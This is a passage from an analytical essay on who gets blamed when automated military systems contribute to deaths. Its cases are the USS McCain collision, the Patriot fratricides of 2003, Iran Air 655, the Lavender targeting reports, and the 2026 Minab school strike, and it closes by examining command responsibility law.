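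In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, its summary of the 2019 investigation, the NTSB gives the probable cause as the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the crew's confusion, their failure to follow emergency procedures, and the use of backup mode as contributing factors.

A few months later, the same agency reversed this order for the Uber crash and ranked the operator first among the causes. The difference is partly defensible, because the sailors were paying attention and trying to steer, whereas Vasquez was looking away from the road. But neither the Navy nor Uber had prepared its operators for the most dangerous moment of the job.

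The NTSB criticized the console less severely than later news coverage might suggest. It found that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision" but left the design out of its statement of probable cause. The emphasis on training seems right, since a crew that understood the override button could have recovered even with this console. Still, the two errors that sent the ship off course were easy to make and hard to see. According to Task & Purpose, the NTSB observed that physical throttles make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed.

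Both investigations concluded that the steering had not malfunctioned. Because the equipment had behaved as designed, like the autopilot on Air France 447, human error was the most visible failure. The Naval Safety Command's later summary, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, lists the console's design among failures "on part of the leadership and watchstanders", although none of them had designed it.

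### Charges, pleas and sentences

The Navy first used non-judicial punishment, which a senior officer imposes without a trial. It removed Sanchez from command, reprimanded him and took $4,498 of his pay, according to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*. In January 2018 it announced that he would also face criminal charges of negligent homicide, hazarding a vessel and dereliction of duty.

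On 25 May 2018 Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction, and prosecutors dropped the other two charges. He told the court, "I am ultimately responsible and stand accountable," Stars and Stripes' *Former USS John S. McCain commander pleads guilty in plea deal* reports. *Former McCain CO sentenced at court-martial for fatal collision* (Simkins, 2018) reports that his lawyers asked for a sentence that reflected "the small slice of responsibility he has", and that the judge told him not to become "the eleventh casualty of McCain". The judge gave him a letter of reprimand and took $2,000 a month from his pay for three months, about two-thirds of one month's basic salary in total. Sanchez also agreed to request retirement. The plea agreement did not reduce the sentence, according to the U.S. Navy's *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018* (2018), so the judge evidently thought a light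 one was enough.

Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler had pleaded guilty to dereliction the day before. He was responsible for training the sailors who steered the ship, but was not on the bridge when it collided. He testified that his own training on the console was a tutorial of about an hour, after which he read the manuals. "We asked for the techs to come over, but they never showed," he said, according to USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018). The judge demoted him by one rank. Butler had asked to keep his rank because it was worth $200,000 more in retirement pay, so he probably lost far more money than his captain did in fines.

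Butler was partly at fault. Some of the sailors had come from a cruiser without this console, and he had approved them for duty without proper training because the ship was busy. But the charge against him included failing to "gain a proper understanding" of a system on which the Navy had barely trained him.

The Navy also removed the second-in-command, Jesse Sanchez, who was not related to the captain, and punished him without a trial. It faulted his "poor leadership of the ship's training program", according to Navy Times' *McCain second-in-command found guilty of dereliction charge* (2018). Bordeaux lost pay and rank. Of those punished, he best fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB thought the steering transfer had probably come from the other station, and Bordeaux reported the apparent failure as the Navy had trained him to.

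Because Sanchez and Butler pleaded guilty, no contested trial examined how the Navy had introduced the console. Task & Purpose's *The Navy Dodged More Terrible Headlines With McCain Skipper’s Guilty Plea* (2018) pointed out that the captain's plea spared the Navy a public discussion of its training and staffing problems.

### Dereliction of duty and absolute responsibility

To convict someone of dereliction of duty under American military law, prosecutors must show that the person had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether deliberately or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The person need not have foreseen the particular accident. The charges against Sanchez concerned setting a proper watch, navigating safely, taking control during an equipment failure and following standing orders. He could be guilty of neglecting these duties even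 if he had no way to know how the console would behave in backup mode.

By tradition, the Navy holds captains responsible for more than the criminal law does. Its regulations describe a captain's responsibility for the command as "absolute", and delegating a task does not reduce it. In *The Culture of Command*, Pyle (2019), a Navy lawyer, distinguishes this tradition from command responsibility, the doctrine that can make commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes. She notes that the Navy has had little success prosecuting captains for what their crews did. It can enforce the tradition more easily by relieving a captain for "loss of confidence", which ends a career without proof of any crime.

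The tradition applied even to the Fitzgerald's captain, who was asleep when his ship collided. The officer in charge of the bridge had failed to call him as his orders required. The Navy still relieved the captain of command and charged him, though it later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance.

The best argument for the rule is that it makes clear who must prepare the ship. On the McCain, Butler could blame the missing technicians, the technicians could blame the designers, and the officers on the bridge could blame Butler. Captains cannot shift responsibility this way, so they have every reason to find out whether the crew can handle the equipment before there is an emergency. Sanchez could not redesign the console, but he could have made his crew practise dividing the controls, which Bordeaux remembered doing only once or twice. Captains also know the rule when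 they accept command, whereas operators in a moral crumple zone may learn how much responsibility they carried only after an accident.

Trust is another reason. Pyle quotes a 1952 editorial by the journalist Vermont Royster, who conceded that the tradition was cruel to well-intentioned people but warned that without it sailors would lose confidence in those who lead them. A sailor asleep below the waterline has to rely on the captain, which is easier if the captain has a personal stake in the ship's safety.

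One argument against the rule is that a captain's power is limited. Sanchez could not fill a technician's post that his superiors had left empty or rewrite the Navy's training courses, and punishing him does not give other captains the power to do so. The punishment may also satisfy the demand for accountability before anyone has examined decisions made ashore. A commentator on the USNI Blog accepted that "Command is Command" but took the NTSB's findings to mean that the cause lay well beyond the ship.

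Pyle would keep the rule even for machines that make their own decisions. She argues that a captain already answers for officers who disobey orders, and that a machine is more predictable than they are because it stays within its programming. But the McCain's console followed its programming and still confused everyone on the bridge. A machine's designers may be able to predict its behaviour even when the captain who has to answer for it can't.

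She does accept that a commander might deserve less blame if, for example, a higher authority had ordered the use of a machine against the commander's advice. She also warns that liability could discourage commanders from using new technology at all. Sanchez's position was close to her example, since the Navy had installed the console and he distrusted it. But he seems to have worked around its faults and arranged for repairs rather than refusing to sail with it. Programmers were waiting in Singapore to inspect the console when the ship collided.

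On balance, holding a captain absolutely responsible is fair as a condition of command, and Sanchez's decisions about the watch and the timing of the change justified removing him. The homicide charge was much harder to justify. Military law allows a conviction for simple negligence, a lower standard than civilian courts generally apply to homicide, but the deaths also resulted from hidden features of the console and the Navy's failure to provide training. The captain's absolute responsibility would be easier to defend if the people who supplied the equipment were held responsible for it too.

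### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touchscreen console. Galinis said the Navy had made the controls "overly complex", an example of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". He said throttles were probably "the number-one feedback from the fleet".

The Navy's review of the two collisions prompted that feedback. The Navy's engineering command surveyed the fleet about some of the review's recommendations, and sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy was already arranging contracts when the NTSB published its criticism of the touchscreen, in the same month as the announcement, so the NTSB's report did not start the process. The report did add pressure for broader changes. According to GlobalSpec, it recommended that the Navy apply an established design standard, ASTM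 F1166, when modernising its steering controls.

Commanders do not appear to have campaigned for physical throttles before the collision. The three captains in Japan had agreed to avoid the automated functions, and according to a former technician, Navy technicians sometimes disabled the touchscreen so that an accidental tap would not move the rudder. Yet the Navy's system for tracking problems with major equipment contained no report mentioning the console until 2018. Captains who expected to be held responsible for their ships found their own workarounds, but these stayed on individual ships and did not change the console's design. When the fleet was asked what it wanted, it clearly favored physical throttles, although Galinis did not say how many of the respondents were commanders.

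The Navy planned to install the first new throttles in summer 2020 and to spend seven years refitting 32 destroyers and equipping new ones. Physical throttles would help a crew notice mismatched propellers but would not prevent the steering from moving to another station, so the redesign also included simpler screens. In the meantime, the Navy relied on instructions and training. Since autumn 2018, captains have had to certify that their crews know how to transfer control between stations. This gives captains a good reason to check, but the Navy can also use the signed statement against them if a crew gets the transfer wrong.

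## Air-defence crews: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air 655

The McCain's crew had months to practise with the console that confused them, but an air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide whether an approaching object is a missile, an enemy aircraft or a friendly one. By then a computer has often already classified it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew misreported accurate data on their consoles.

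### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers, and reports to a battalion headquarters. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and, after 2003, led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance.

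Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft and airliners also fly. Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" for those conditions, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

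That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception. The Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode, although the evidence for its success was disputed. According to official figures cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles launched at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those launched at Israel. A congressional report put the figure for the whole war below 9%.

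The computer classifies an object by its flight path, its point of origin and whether it follows the rules for the airspace. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. The criteria have to be broad enough for the computer to catch real missiles, but narrow enough that it doesn't classify friendly aircraft as missiles.

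### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into its loss. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, on their radar screen. The object was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed its pilot and navigator.

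The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system", and waiting would have put their lives at risk if the symbol was right.

They also lacked most of what they needed to doubt it. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry's term for this is "autonomous" operation, meaning that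 the battery was working alone, not that the computer fired by itself.

People outside the crew had made the false alarm likely. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide rather than the few that Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for where the Patriot batteries were.

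US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF. The British inquiry listed this failure as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the US Army had programmed the Patriot system and equipped, trained and instructed its crews. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Some press coverage was harsher on the soldiers. The Register (2004) quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

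### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, who oversaw engagements from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. Patriot's newest interceptor uses its own seeker to find its target in the last stage of flight. With no ballistic missile to find, it homed in on an F/A-18 and instantly killed the pilot, Lieutenant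 Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

The commanders' precaution had put a person between the computer and the launch, but that person could order a launch without meaning to. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An officer in that job should know, so this was a lapse, but it was predictable because the Army had introduced the arrangement in the middle of a war and "ready" sounds like a step before the decision to fire.

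An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the director, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and sees the board's reasoning as a clear case of hindsight bias. He doesn't say whether the Army issued the reprimand. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

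### Why the Army trained crews to trust it

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The job had become harder, but the Army cut crews' training and assigned less experienced soldiers to it. According to Bode and Watts, the officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. The British inquiry described the crew as "fully trained", which is compatible with Hawley's account. The crew had met the Army's standard, but that standard rewarded what the Army's own board called "rote drills" and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms.

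The job also made crews prone to automation complacency. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, described the work in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's account vindicates his own warnings, but an outside group that advises the Pentagon, the Defense Science Board (2005), reached similar conclusions. It judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the board found the software, displays and operating rules poorly matched to that war. They were suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq fired those nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

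With so few real missiles, many of the alarms from even very reliable software would be false. If it had misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as an attacking missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. An operator who trusted every warning would eventually have fired at a friendly aircraft. In fact, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

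Some crews had seen signs of the problem. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who travelled with Patriot units and saw operators wondering whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". The Defense Science Board wrote that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix.

*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Patriot and Vincennes accidents partly to flaws in military acquisition and software development. Hawley describes the usual acquisition process as a waterfall, in which officials fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most of the realistic testing until the design is nearly finished. By then there is rarely time or money to change the design, so operators have to compensate for its remaining flaws.

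After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests.

### Iran Air 655: the screens and the reports

The cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and weapons controls that can track many ships and aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic.

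The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, after its captain held his fire. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew said.

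| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending towards the ship |
| Identity | The IFF code that the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned to the airliner | An Iranian F-14 |
| Route | Inside its assigned air corridor | Veering off into an attack position |

The F-14 report began with a single military IFF signal. The operator had aimed the query at the airfield and did not move it as the airliner flew on, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and nothing it showed ruled out an F-14.

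The report of a descent is harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly called out, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his console showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming disregard information that does not fit.

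Bode and Watts's explanation places more of the fault in the system. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, the label operators use to look up an aircraft, and the old number had passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a real descent. This would explain the error without assuming that an operator misread a plain figure, though it does not excuse the adviser, who could have checked the airliner itself.

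The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, judged that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also directing the gun battle, with one of his two guns jammed. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off because it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an attacker. It did not answer repeated warnings, and he fired when it was about nine miles away.

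Rogers had the authority to wait longer, but he lacked the information that would have made waiting seem safe. The large screens he relied on could not show altitude in real time. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, received the same radar data, and its captain concluded that the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker. The data were therefore enough to reach the right conclusion, although the Sides was about 18 miles away and was not fighting gunboats. Rogers's decision was a predictable lapse at worst. His adviser's lapse was plainer, because his own console showed the correct altitude.

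### "It performed as designed"

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had already reported, based on leaked findings, that senior Navy officers had feared for Aegis's reputation, but that the blame had fallen on its operators.

Crowe's finding about the sensors was correct, but he also recommended changing the displays so that a captain could pick out crucial information and see on the main screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Although Aegis had performed as designed, its designers had left altitude off that screen. The Navy spent seven years researching such problems and redesigned parts of the interface, so it did not treat the failure as the crew's alone.

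Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. He acknowledged mistakes on the ship but found no "culpable conduct", and said that Rogers had done what the nation expected of him. The only sanction was a letter of censure from Crist to the air-warfare adviser, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names as Commander Lustig. Such letters are meant to be private and do not go on an officer's record. Crowe argued that the publicity made this impossible, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn.

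No one in the Navy faced discipline. Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit, a senior decoration, for his time in command of the ship. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

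### A minimal but impossible role

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, examined 28 systems and several shootdowns, and argue that such failures follow from how militaries have automated air defence. As computers took over tracking, classifying and aiming, the operator's job shrank to watching and occasionally overruling. But to overrule a computer well, operators need to understand how it classifies targets, know what else is happening in the airspace, and have the time and ability to question its output. Automation tends to erode all three. Several short-range systems can go from detecting a target to firing at it in about six seconds. Operators are left with a "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex role", in which they are unintentionally "set up to fail".

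Hawley largely agrees. He says officials accept little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control".

Bode and Watts add that "human error" then becomes the preferred explanation, because blaming a person seems more acceptable than questioning the automation. After an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, killing 176 people, Iran's foreign minister blamed "human error". Bode and Watts want international law to require their three conditions for weapons that select their own targets.

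Much of the best reply comes from Hawley himself. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving each interception will be overwhelmed, and people on the ground will die. An essay in War on the Rocks likewise argues that ships defending themselves at superhuman speed sometimes do better without a human in the loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who favour human control of weapons, accept that milder forms may be enough for some systems that defend against rockets and missiles. On this view, people can exercise control before the emergency by deciding where a system operates, what it may fire at and when it may run automatically.

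Iran Air 655 is also stronger evidence against Bode and Watts's argument than they acknowledge. People identified the target and chose to fire, and the computer correctly recorded the aircraft's altitude. More human judgement in the final minute would not obviously have helped, though a better display might have.

The reply is convincing for barrages of ballistic missiles but much weaker for the Tornado, a single aircraft in a sky full of friendly ones. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and they needed codes, communications and practice with false alarms more than speed. If militaries exercise control mainly through design and planning, the designers and planners should answer for the failures. The reply is a case for automating the decision and includes no reason to hold the person at the console responsible for it.

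### Blame without punishment

In these cases, the punishment for a failure did not match the official explanation of it. Investigators attributed the Iran Air shootdown largely to mistakes by the crew, but the Pentagon then cleared all of them. The Navy, by contrast, prosecuted the McCain's captain.

There are good reasons to treat combat differently. Crowe argued that captains under threat have to act on the weight of the evidence and need some latitude. The Navy had reprimanded the captain of the Stark for failing to defend his ship, so if it had punished Rogers for defending his, other captains would have risked punishment either way. But clearing the crew was also in the institution's interest. A finding of culpability would have weakened the claim that Iran was mainly responsible, and a trial would have opened the looser rules for opening fire and the design of the displays to scrutiny.

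Armed forces do not always protect their members from punishment. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison over the shooting down of Flight 752, including the commander of the crew that shot it down.

Elish defines a moral crumple zone by public blame and the protection of the technology's reputation, not by punishment. By that definition, the Vincennes case largely qualifies, even though the crew were not punished. They worked with poor displays and very little time, and the official account praised the equipment and faulted the crew. The case is mild because the same account blamed Iran more than the crew, and the adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance.

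The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, even though it had less control than Rogers did. Both governments said that the crew had followed its rules, and the British inquiry openly criticised the software criteria and the training. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown comes closest. Investigators wanted to reprimand that officer for failing to stop a launch within moments, when the Army's own arrangements had made the launch easy to trigger by accident.

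Being spared punishment matters a great deal to the person concerned, and Rogers and Vasquez did not suffer the same thing. But sparing someone punishment can also leave a doubtful explanation unchallenged. A sailor or soldier who faces charges can call witnesses and challenge the evidence about the equipment. The petty officer who reported the descent had no such hearing, so no court tested whether he misread his screen or looked up a track number that Aegis had reassigned.

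## AI-assisted targeting and the law of command responsibility

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, because a missile might have been coming at them. An officer who approves a bombing target from a list usually faces no such deadline, yet one Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name a computer supplied.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

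Lavender is an Israeli army system that reportedly scores people in Gaza by how closely their data match those of known militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that 20 seconds was normally enough to make sure the target was male.

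The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Abraham's sources said this figure came from a manual check of several hundred names. GZERO Media, citing the Guardian, reports that the system identified 37,000 people as potential targets. If both numbers are right, about 3,700 of them did not belong on the list by the army's own standard. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of the mistakes.

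These claims come from anonymous officers. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked. The army disputes the account and told CNN that it was not using AI to identify terrorists, although GZERO Media notes that it did not deny Lavender's existence. The army has also described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

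The army's description of its rules and the officers' description of their work could both be accurate. If so, the rule's main effect is that an officer who approves a wrong name in 20 seconds has broken it. Uber's unenforced phone ban had a similar effect on its safety drivers. Officers could in principle have rejected a name or asked for more time, but they lacked the information to reject one for a good reason, and senior commanders had decided that they could do without it. No one appears to have been publicly disciplined over Lavender's errors.

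### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other Iranian officials have given figures above 175. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

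The *New York Times* reported in March that US Central Command had taken the coordinates from an out-of-date database. Crust News reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintained the database, had never recorded the school as separate from the compound. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

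AI was certainly used during the campaign, and the main system was Maven, made by the software company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a Pentagon official who said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the official, it also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and proposed weapons and directions of attack.

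Whether AI contributed to this strike is disputed. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how far the military had used AI in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources for its headline claim and called the early speculation about AI wrong. The Decoder, summarising later reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, described failures in the military's databases and a missed note identifying the site as a school. But according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

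These accounts may be consistent. Software that draws on an outdated database will repeat the database's errors, and officers who trust the software may skip a check that would have exposed them. But that is a guess about what "overreliance" means. Most of the public evidence that AI played a part in hitting the school comes from a news organisation's description of a report the Pentagon has not released. This evidence does not establish which system the investigators meant, whether that system proposed the school as a target, or how long anyone spent reviewing the target.

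Central Command, under Admiral Brad Cooper, directed the war, but no official has publicly identified who put the school on the target list or who gave the strike final approval. Michigan Public (2026) reported that formal investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who fired. According to Lawfare, the general who led the investigation came from outside the chain of command of the people involved. Central Command received the findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation.

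In July the Pentagon told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, Hegseth's advisers had reportedly told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections. No disciplinary action appears to have become public.

The most detailed official findings therefore come from outside the United States. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that, according to the mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school, whereas Cooper had testified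 that it stood on an active cruise missile base.

The mission said that the United States aimed at the school building itself, so the school was not hit by missiles that missed the compound. That does not mean anyone knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the US acted "wilfully", which it defined to include recklessness. On this view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. The mission attributed this to the United States as a state, not to any named officer. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

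So far, Minab does not follow Elish's pattern. President Trump first blamed Iran, many commentators blamed AI, and no operator has publicly taken the blame. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, blames the institution, which seems right on the available evidence. The best chance to prevent the deaths came years before the war, when somebody could have corrected the database. A sailor who launched a missile at coordinates from headquarters probably could not check what stood there. If that sailor or a junior analyst were punished alone, Minab would become a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

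### What a commander answers for

Command responsibility applies to commanders who failed to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control, even though they did not order those crimes. A commander who orders an attack on civilians commits a crime directly.

The most famous command responsibility case is that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whose forces killed many thousands of civilians in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. His lawyers argued before an American military commission that he had neither ordered the killings nor known about them, and that American attacks had cut his communications. Many of the killers in Manila were naval troops over whom he had little practical authority. The commission sentenced him to death. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, holding that a commander must take the measures within his power to control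 his troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his army and were now punishing him for lacking it.

The judgment left it unclear how much a commander had to know. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is more precise. To convict a military commander, prosecutors must prove that:

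- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the Court can try
- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to commit it
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

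International courts treat effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever title the person holds. A nominal commander without that ability should be acquitted.

The third requirement also makes commanders liable only for failing to do what was possible. In 2018 the Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate crimes in another country.

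The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court, though the Court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member. Article 28 of the Court's statute is therefore most useful here as a careful statement of what a fair conviction requires.

### Why the doctrine fits a machine badly

Article 28 concerns crimes by "forces", which means people. Lavender and Maven are equipment and form no intentions, so they cannot commit a war crime. If no person committed one either, a commander has no crime to answer for. The duty to punish makes no sense for them either, because a general can court-martial a soldier but can only switch off, repair or restrict a program. Pyle compared a machine to an officer who disobeys orders when she defended the Navy's tradition of absolute responsibility. That comparison does not work in criminal law, which requires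 an offender.

The knowledge requirement is also hard to apply. Under Article 28, commanders must have known, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes. Commanders who adopt a system that is wrong 10% of the time know that it will misidentify people, but not which people. A known error rate is a reason to demand better checks, but it does not show that the officers who approve the targets are committing crimes, and most of them may sincerely believe that each target is lawful.

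The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness is usually not enough. An officer who wrongly but honestly took a school for a military building might not have committed any crime that the Court can try, in which case the officer's commander could not be guilty under Article 28 either. Some other international tribunals have accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, as the UN mission did for Minab. American officials have said that their country would not "deliberately target" a school, which denies intent but does not address recklessness.

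Lawyers could extend the doctrine to machines by treating them as subordinates. This would be a mistake because it would make commanders criminally liable for behaviour they could neither foresee nor change. Yamashita's case shows how harsh such liability can be, even though his subordinates were people who could have obeyed him. A commander who had no information about how a system chose targets, no authority to refuse it and no time to check its output should not be convicted for its errors.

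A better approach is to ask what the commander personally decided. A commander who orders an attack with a weapon known to be unable to tell soldiers from civilians may be directly guilty of an indiscriminate attack, and prosecutors need not prove that the weapon was a subordinate. If Abraham's sources are right about Lavender, investigators taking this approach would focus on the commanders who knew the error rate and dropped the requirement to check, rather than on the officer who had 20 seconds to review each target. Whether the commanders' decision was criminal would depend on what checks were feasible and what happened in particular attacks, which no court has examined.

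### Discipline needs much less proof

Armed forces can end an officer's career without proving command responsibility. The US Navy removed the captain of the USS John S. McCain before he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, an offence that does not require a crime by a subordinate. A superior can also reprimand officers or remove them from command based on a general judgement that they performed badly.

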